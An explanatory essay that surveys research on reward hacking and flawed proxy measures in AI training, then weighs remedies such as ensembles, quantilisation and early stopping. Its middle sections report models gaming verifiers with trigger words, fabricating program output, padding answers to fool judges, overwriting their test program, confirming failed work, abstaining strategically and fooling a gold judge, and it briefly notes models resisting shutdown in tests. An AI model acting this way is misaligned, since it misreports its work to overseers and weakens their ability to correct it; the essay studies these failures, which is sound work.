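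It is also unclear whether random false passes or random false failures do more harm. In experiments by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, the system scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, against 20.8 with correct marks. Their mathematical model gives the opposite order for very long training. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the share of wrong answers to a quarter if there are only false passes, but only to a half if there are also false failures. Near the end of training almost every answer is right. Without false failures, only wrong answers fail, so they are easy to distinguish, whereas false failures mix them with right answers. The systems in the experiments were far from that stage when training stopped.

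One result casts doubt on much of this evidence. A Qwen model trained with random rewards gained 21.4 points on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 29.1 points when trained with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the problems in earlier training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still dispute the cause, but 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi survey used a Qwen model, so some of the apparent tolerance of inaccurate rewards may reflect what these models had already learned.

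### False passes that a system can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, avoided contamination by generating new sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can work out the answers exactly, so the experiment has an unusually good measure of the truth. With a perfect verifier, training raised two models' scores from about 20% to about 90%. The team then added errors of a known kind. The table shows the scores that Gupta and Joshi quote, and the comparable score with a perfect verifier is 85.6%.

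| Error in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random, at rates of 20% and 50% | Slower learning, mostly similar final score |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning |
| Fails right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Passes wrong answers close to the right one | Progress stops early |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Progress stops at 64.3% |
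| Passes any answer containing "python" | Collapse to 0.6% |

The models learned to avoid the false failures. When the verifier rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both went on to learn arithmetic, because a reward still required a correct answer.

False passes removed that requirement. With "Certainly", the model started with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, since nothing discouraged it. With "python", it wrote a program it couldn't run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.05, but the correct answer is 79.637.

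To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They measure how many standard deviations each answer's true mark is above or below its group's average, then average this over the answers that contain the trigger. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, right answers count as +1 and wrong ones as −1. If three quarters of the answers containing "python" are wrong, the trigger's conditional advantage is −0.5. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and common ones with a positive value tended to stop progress early. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly disappeared, because the system seldom produced them and training meanwhile favoured right answers.

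The team halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by limiting it to those on one side of the right answer. The new verifier made fewer errors at first but led to worse results than the original, probably because it pushed the system towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Real checkers have faults of this kind. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a mathematics checker that allows a small relative error. It accepts an answer that is off by one if and only if the right answer is 10,000 or more. Its tolerance is far smaller than the 10% and 100% that Egashira and colleagues tried, so it would probably do less harm in training.

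### A real test suite with holes

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied accidental faults in the tests used for reward. Plesner and colleagues had used Python problems from a collection called MBPP, which has only a few tests per problem, so some wrong programs pass. A later project added roughly a hundred tests for each problem. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones, and repeated this with five random seeds. Zhang had fixed the main comparison and the criterion for judging it in advance.

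The copy that trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other copy. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, it was 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 ahead to 0.74 behind. The original tests had inflated the reward without measurably harming the system's ability.

These false passes were systematic, like the errors in the arithmetic experiment, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. But the share of false passes among rewarded answers didn't grow during training, and untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. If a group contains both a right program and a wrong one that passes, they receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with any passes, every pass was false and training did favour wrong programs. Those programs had little in common,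 however, and the 55 confirmed wrong programs for the largest single fault were all different.

A likely explanation is that "python" earned a reward on every question, whereas a hole in one problem's tests doesn't help with the next. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and training lasted only 400 steps. A stronger system might detect a flaw that many weak test suites share, such as leaving out unusual inputs.

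### When another model does the marking

Language models that mark answers have the same weaknesses from one question to the next. Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, the system's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's marks kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, but Plesner's team did only one run with each judge and didn't establish how the system was raising its marks.

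The exploitation is easy to see in other experiments. In one by Zhao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the system's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When researchers built eight biases into judges, however, systems exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but did not exploit the other two.

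An agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, can mislead a judge just as easily. It may politely confirm a booking that failed. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges pass such work in simulated customer service. An attempt counted as successful if the database ended up in the right state. A judge with general instructions passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. After the team used attempts with known results to improve the instructions, the same judge passed 11.5%.

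This is a third fewer errors, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many, and the whole difference comes from three attempts. If the two sets of instructions were equally good, one or the other would win all three disagreements by chance a quarter of the time. The 17.3% is more informative than the improvement, although it also comes from a small sample. The team used the judges only to evaluate agents. A developer who trained agents on a judge's scores would be rewarding them for confident reports of work they hadn't done.

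An agent that can access the marking system has a more direct route to reward. In an experiment by Wu and Tang that Gupta and Joshi include, a small model could overwrite the program that tested its code. It first tried to tamper with the program and failed, and went back to solving the problems. Later it succeeded, and by the end it was tampering in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Larger models find loopholes too, and in tests of 13 leading models on tasks with automatic graders, the models exploited the graders in between 0% and 22.3% of cases.

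### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly. On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%.

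They call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a reward. The proof assumes that a response can contain just as many citations and as much jargon whether or not it gives an answer. But under that assumption, a long response that ends with "yes" earns the same reward as one without the "yes". The proof therefore shows only that abstaining doesn't reduce the reward, not that it increases it.

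A limit on length gave the system an incentive to leave out the answer. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, more than would fit. The system filled the space, and the answer, which was supposed to come last, was usually cut off. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an optimiser gives up whatever uses resources without adding to the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't tell whether the system learned to avoid answering or merely ran out of room. Testing the trained system with a higher limit would help to settle this.

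It is also uncertain whether the system could still reason about the law. When it answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but it answered only about 35 questions. On a smaller set of questions, it answered five and got one right.

### The truth is a measurement too

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked what they called the "true reward" during training, counting a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. It stayed close to zero and gave little sign of trouble. On the 320 questions, the system began with 50% right and 40% wrong, an average of 0.10, and ended with 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, an average of about 0.04. A system that guesses scores almost the same as one that says nothing, so the true reward barely reflected the most important change, which was that the system had stopped answering most questions.

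Plesner and colleagues treated the original MBPP tests as free of error, but Zhang's experiment used tests of this kind as its faulty reward. Of the programs an untrained model wrote that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. The comparison between noisy and correct marks may still be sound, because the same tests scored both, but the scores are probably too high.

Zhang's extra tests were also imperfect. They rejected 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded, and Zhang audited all of them under written rules. Under the first version of the rules, 68.8% of the programs counted as wrong. As the audit uncovered more faulty tests, invalid inputs and similar problems, the figure fell to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. The audit therefore did not confirm an error in more than half of the programs that had appeared to be false passes.

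Even a formal proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement given to the checker. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

The standard can also fail because of the training it is supposed to assess. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers trained systems against judges and used a separate gold judge to measure the answers' true quality. The gold judge detected when systems exploited judges that didn't reason before marking. But when the training judges did reason, the systems learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge too, so its scores alone would have indicated success. The systems also won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

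## How can a goal be set when its measure is known to be fallible?

People who know that a measure is faulty usually still need one. A hospital has to decide how to treat its patients, and developers can't train a system without some way to score its answers. They can look for a better measure or rely less on the one they have. Every remedy requires some prior knowledge, and the remedies differ mostly in what people need to know.

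### More measures, and better ones for a few cases

Averaging several measures helps most if their errors are unrelated. In the earlier example of choosing among a hundred options, true values and errors each had a variance of 1, and the top scorer's true value was about 1.77 on average. Averaging four measures with independent errors raises that to 2.24. If half of the error variance is common to all four, it is 1.97, and adding more measures of the same kind could never raise it above 2.05. People therefore need some reason to think that a new measure goes wrong in different cases from the existing ones before they add it.

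A more accurate measure may cost too much to use on every option. A company could use the cheap measure to pick the top ten of the hundred options and ask experts to assess only those. If the experts made no mistakes, the option they picked would be worth about 2.4 on average, close to the 2.5 from assessing all hundred. But they would never see good options that the cheap measure had rejected, so it is worth sending them a few low scorers too.

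### Measures that are harder to game

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests ways to protect a measure from people who have a reason to raise it.

| Design | How it hinders gaming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People can't aim at a measure they don't know | It wears off, and people may not know what to work towards |
| Randomisation | Exploiting one part of the measure pays off only sometimes | It can seem unfair, and random weights fit the goal less well |
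| Diversification | Neglecting one part of the goal lowers some other score | Each new measure needs its own protection |
| Choosing the measure afterwards | Administrators can discard a measure that someone has gamed | Feedback comes late, and administrators can play favourites |

A school that bases its results half on reading and half on arithmetic gives science and art no weight. Even a rough measure, such as hours of art teaching, would discourage it from cutting art completely. But Manheim warns that testing more subjects takes up teaching time and doesn't help if pupils cheat in all the tests. If administrators choose the measure afterwards, Manheim would let them adjust only part of it, under a procedure everyone knows beforehand, and would prefer to leave the decision to someone not directly involved.

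Manheim supports these designs with reasoning and examples, not trials, so it is unclear how much gaming each would prevent. The designs also require administrators to understand the goal apart from the measure, or they wouldn't recognise gaming. Sometimes the safest course is to attach no reward to a measure and use it only to find problems, though it may not stay limited to that use. Researchers developed a British phonics check to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but officials began using it to grade teachers and schools.

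A measure is hard to keep secret for long because people work out what earns rewards. Developers can't expect to hide the measure they train a system on, since the system receives so many rewards during training, but they can keep a different measure out of training. The forum post *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that it is better to keep some measures out, because the measures left out determine how well developers can later check the result.

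A reserve measure also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions of a system. If they test twenty equally good versions and keep the one with the highest reserve score, that score will be too high by about 1.9 standard uncertainties on average. A reserve measure also needs to make different mistakes from the training measure, because trained systems learned to fool the gold judge even though it had played no part in their training.

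### Subtracting the uncertainty

A school is comparing two reading courses. One has an estimated gain of 10 ± 1 points and the other 12 ± 4, where the second number is the standard uncertainty. If the school subtracts one standard uncertainty from each, it gets 9 and 8 and buys the first course. If it subtracts only half, it gets 9.5 and 10 and buys the second. The measurements don't determine how much to subtract. That depends on how much the school minds a disappointing course compared with missing a good one. (Shrinkage, by contrast, corrects a predictable overestimate and involves no dislike of risk.)

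The school also needs to know the uncertainties, and published estimates of them are often too small. The penalty is largest for whatever is unfamiliar, so a school that always applies it may never learn how good a new course is.

For reward models, developers can estimate uncertainty with an *ensemble*, several models trained from different starting points or on different data samples. They can subtract the spread of the models' scores from the average, or use the lowest score. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help reduce overoptimisation, the decline that Gao and colleagues had measured with a gold model. Neth mentions this technique but points out that a set of proxies can still miss something that nobody can measure.

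An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its members share. Write the error of model i as b + eᵢ, where b is common to all the models and eᵢ is its own. The average error is b + ē, where ē is the average of the separate errors. Model i's score therefore differs from the ensemble's average by

(b + eᵢ) − (b + ē) = eᵢ − ē

The shared error b has dropped out, so the spread is the same whether b is zero or enormous.

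In the earlier example, raters' preference for length put a padded answer 0.5 ahead of a better one. Five reward models trained on these raters' choices might put the padded answer ahead by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The standard deviation is less than 0.1, yet all five models rank the wrong answer higher. Because the models agree, the developers would be more confident in the mistake than if they had trained only one.

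### An experiment with discounted rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two kinds of uncertainty. One is disagreement among five estimates that the system itself makes of an action's value, and the other is disagreement among three simulated human annotators. The system chooses the action with the highest discounted score:

score = estimated value / (1 + 2u)

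where u is the average of the two standard deviations.

In the simplest test, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, while entering a trap square earns 4, even though it counts against the true objective. Singha ran each version ten times and counted visits to the trap per attempt near the end of training.

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
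| Estimates both uncertainties but doesn't use them to discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for its own disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, discounting reduced visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard method. Estimating uncertainty alone did little good, which fits the idea that an uncertainty estimate matters only if the system acts on it.

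But the test was easier than a real one would be. Singha programmed one annotator to give ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement marked the traps by design. According to the formulas in the appendix, all three annotators' ratings also centred on the true reward, so their average would have revealed the traps without any discounting. If real raters all liked a trap, they would agree about it, and the part of the discount based on disagreement would disappear.

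The agent also fell short of its true objective. Its true return rose from −19.8 with ordinary learning to −4.0 with discounting, while the return it observed was 9.1. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but the difference between 9.1 and −4.0 is 13.1. The gap with ordinary learning was 77.6, so discounting cut it by about 83%, not the 96% Singha reports.

In a simulation of a walking robot, ordinary methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounting system stayed near 110. Singha counts this as a success because a reference system with a penalty for jerky movements had averaged 108. But a system that had simply learned less might also have ended up near 110.

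Another difficulty with dividing by uncertainty is that it makes sense only if the scale has a real zero. Options estimated at 12 and 10, with average uncertainties of 4 and 1, get scores of 1.3 and 3.3, so the safer one ranks higher. Subtracting 11 from both estimates keeps the gap between them the same but changes the scores to 0.1 and −0.3, so the riskier one ranks higher. Reward models trained on preferences determine only the differences between answers' scores, so a developer would have to choose a zero before using this formula with one. Subtracting the uncertainty rather than dividing by it avoids the problem.

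### Choosing at random among the better options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit the damage from whatever a measure leaves out. The announcement of Taylor's paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's method is *quantilisation*:

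1. Take a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the trades that human employees make.
2. Rank these actions by the measure.
3. Keep only the top fraction q, and choose one at random, in proportion to how common each action was.

If q is 0.1, each action that remains becomes ten times as likely and the others become impossible, so the expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level. In general, the limit is 1/q times the ordinary level. It holds even if nobody has measured the harm or knows what causes it. Taking the best of ten random draws gives the same tenfold limit, because an option can win only if one of the draws produces it.

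In Gans's example, the highest reward went to C, the worst of three answers, which the language model originally gave only 2% of the time.

| Fraction kept, q | Probability of C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Keeping the top half of the distribution works better than any amount of the training Gans describes, which reaches at most 0.86. But keeping too small a fraction leaves only the worst answer, so someone has to choose the fraction, q.

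*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how selective an agent should be when some of the rewards it observes are false. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those that showed a reward above some cut-off, and stays there. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one state in a hundred may show a false reward. The best guarantee comes from a cut-off of 1 − √0.01, or 0.9. About a tenth of the states pass, so the chance of picking a false one is at most about one in ten, and the agent can expect a true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that went to the state with the highest observed reward might get a true reward of 0. If only one state in 10,000 is false, the guarantee rises to 0.98. Choosing the cut-off this way requires an estimate of how many rewards are false, but not which ones.

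Quantilisation can do better than choosing at random when the measure is right about most options, although Worley doubts that it can help, because it isn't clear how a system would beat random choice without enough optimisation. In the earlier example, in which one score in a hundred contained a typing error of 10, a random choice from the top tenth has an average true value of 1.6, compared with 0 for a completely random choice and 1.1 for the top scorer out of a hundred.

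A stronger objection is that the guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. A tenfold increase in crashes may be acceptable if human traders cause one every million days, but not if they cause one every hundred. For a new task, there may be no human behaviour to start from. The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. A system that quantilises six choices in a row with q = 0.1 can make a harmful combination of them up to a million times as likely. It could quantilise whole plans instead, but that would require a trusted distribution of plans.

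### Stopping early

Developers can also stop optimising before the measure reaches its highest value. In Gans's example, average quality peaks at 0.86 when the optimisation pressure p is about 30. Quality is 0.04 below that peak if they stop at 10, and 0.31 below it if they continue to 200. Because stopping too early reduces quality much less than stopping too late in this example, a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should aim below their best guess.

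Karwowski and colleagues proposed a rule for stopping reinforcement learning early enough to avoid the decline in true reward. To use it, developers would have to supply an upper limit on how far the true reward can differ from the proxy.

Maier and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because developers can't write down the true objective and so can't measure the tails that determine whether strong optimisation does harm. They also expect capable systems to resist correction, since being switched off would usually stop them from scoring well, so passing the breaking point might be irreversible. They therefore call for limiting optimisation, either by stopping training with a safety margin or by using models too small for developers to optimise further.

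This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish where to stop. Nobody can tell how much margin a particular limit leaves without knowing where the breaking point is. The claim that harm is a plausible default also rests on an argument about how many things a proxy leaves out, not on a measurement of the tails. A developer could at least stay within the range of pressure where independent checks have found the results still improving.

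A similar remedy for people is to reward them for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it. Manheim suggests that salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a target have less reason to steal one another's customers than those who must outsell everyone else. But the standard can itself become a target. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible.

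### Changing the measure along the way

Any fixed proxy may eventually fail, so people could replace it before it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out an ideal version of this strategy. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the gain in true utility from spending a little more on it. The proxy covers only the two attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, all others stay fixed, and the designers choose a new pair whenever the sensitivities change.

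In their recommendation system, the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose revenue is 7, engagement and diversity are 5 each, and well-being is 1, so the attributes add up to 18. A small increase in well-being uses the least of the 100 and a small increase in revenue uses the most, so the proxy should cover those two. With engagement and diversity still at 5, the squares of revenue and well-being can total 50, and their sum is largest when each is 5. The four attributes then add up to 20, the highest possible.

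To do this, the designers have to measure well-being, which they had left out because it was so hard to measure. Neth objects more generally that people would hardly need a proxy if they could do everything the method assumes: measure every attribute, know how much each contributes to true utility, and hold constant the attributes that the proxy ignores.

In Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, try to build a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. This won't necessarily find the best possible state, and things may get worse from the first step, but it avoids a long decline.

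Neth doubts that people will always be able to tell even whether a measure is making things better or worse. The harm may take years to appear, and if things do get worse, the cause may be a natural disaster or a hostile rival rather than the measure. Institutions may also have legal reasons to keep using a failing measure. An AI system might not let people switch it off. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, though it is unclear how much of this was role-play. Even so, Neth thinks that making systems accept shutdown is arguably easier than building the best proxy for every situation.

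A comparison group can help show whether a target caused a change. If half the schools in a city, chosen at random, adopt a new target, a bad winter will affect both halves alike, and the difference between them will reflect the target. Waiting is the only way to learn about delayed effects, so nobody should raise the pressure again until any damage from the last increase has had time to appear.

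### Treating the objective as evidence

A system could also treat its stated objective as evidence of what people want. The hospital chose low temperature readings as a target with antibiotics and nursing in mind, and under those treatments a lower reading does indicate recovery. The target is therefore good evidence that the hospital wants infections cured, but poor evidence that it wants every patient to have paracetamol before a reading, since nobody had considered that.

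Suppose a system estimates that giving paracetamol is worth 10 if the hospital mainly wants patients to be comfortable, and −20 if it mainly wants to detect infections. If comfort is 60% likely to be the aim, giving the drug is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Asking a doctor first subtracts 1, but the system then gives the drug only if comfort is the aim, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If the system is 99% sure that comfort is the aim, giving the drug without asking is worth 9.7 and asking is worth only 8.9. The system therefore asks only while it is unsure enough about the aim, and it will stop asking if it becomes wrongly confident.

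Researchers have developed this idea as the *assistance game*, in which a system learns a person's preferences by interacting with them. Singha notes that such models need strong assumptions about how rational people are. Neth doubts that learning people's preferences is any easier than constructing a proxy because, under the usual assumptions, anyone who knows all of a person's preferences also knows that person's utility function.

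Worley is more pessimistic. A system that infers what people value still optimises for what it has inferred, so Worley expects it to go wrong under enough pressure, perhaps without anyone noticing. Worley also sees little hope in optimising the values directly, since people know them only through observation. Practical measures might make the problem small enough to ignore, and Worley concedes that these may be the best available but finds the risks unattractive.

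A critic replied that people can make a system's picture of the world accurate enough for practical purposes, and that the remaining task of matching the stated goal to the real one is difficult but not impossible. The critic also suggested giving systems narrow goals with few side effects, or accepting a change only if it improves some measures and makes none worse. This last rule is safer than maximising one number, but noise makes it very restrictive. With ten independent measures, a change that truly improved each by one standard uncertainty would pass only about 18% of the time. The rule also does not protect anything that all ten measures omit.

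Worley's argument is strongest against relying on one of these remedies under unlimited optimisation pressure. It is weaker against a system that combines them, with limited pressure and regular checks, because they fail in different circumstances. An ensemble misses a bias that its members share, but an audit by people without that bias may find it, and quantilisation limits the harm in the meantime.

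### A tutor that works for test scores

Suppose a school wants an AI tutor to improve its pupils' mathematics, and the developers plan to reward the tutor for marks on a weekly quiz. The school has records of lessons by its human tutors. It also has results from a reserve test with unfamiliar questions, which pupils sit three months later. These figures are invented:

| Lesson | Share of human tutors' lessons | Gain on quiz | Gain on reserve test |
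|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then new problems | 45% | 6 | 5 |
| Practice with corrections | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| Reading from the textbook | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| Rehearsing likely quiz questions | 3% | 9 | 0 |

A tutor that maximised quiz marks would only rehearse quiz questions, and its pupils would gain nothing on the reserve test. Copying the human tutors would give an average gain of about 4.0. An uncertainty penalty would not help, because repeated quizzes would confirm that rehearsal raises marks. Quantilising with q = 0.3 would lead to rehearsal in 10% of lessons and an average gain of 4.5. With q = 0.1, rehearsal would rise to 30% of lessons and the average gain would fall to 3.5, which is worse than copying.

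The school should first fix the fault it knows about. Teachers could write half of each quiz after the week's lessons, using unfamiliar kinds of question. If pupils do as well on these questions as on the reserve test, rehearsal will now raise quiz marks by 4.5 and explanation will raise them by 5.5. Even a tutor that maximises quiz marks will then choose explanation, which raises reserve test marks by 5.

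The new quiz will have faults that nobody has found, so the school should still limit the pressure to raise scores. If the tutor chooses only from the top 45% of the human tutors' lessons, it will give nothing but explanation, and the limit will do no harm. Later, the limit may keep the tutor from inventing a better kind of lesson than any in the records. The school could allow new kinds of lesson a few at a time, as long as it tests them.

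Each term, the school could randomly assign 200 pupils to the new version of the tutor and 200 to the previous one, then compare their average marks on the reserve test. If marks have a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the two averages has a standard uncertainty of 1. The school might adopt the new version only if its average is more than 1 mark higher. A version that is really 1 mark worse would then pass about 2% of the time, while one that is 2 marks better would fail about 16% of the time. Those odds are reasonable if adopting a worse version would do more harm than delaying a better one. The developers should not train the tutor on the reserve test, and they should wait for the results before training it further.

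Neither test measures whether pupils still like mathematics. Teachers can find out by sitting in on lessons and talking to pupils, and the school should let teachers halt the programme without having to turn what they hear into a score. If pupils begin to dread their sessions, the school should stop and change the lessons, even if marks on both tests are rising.
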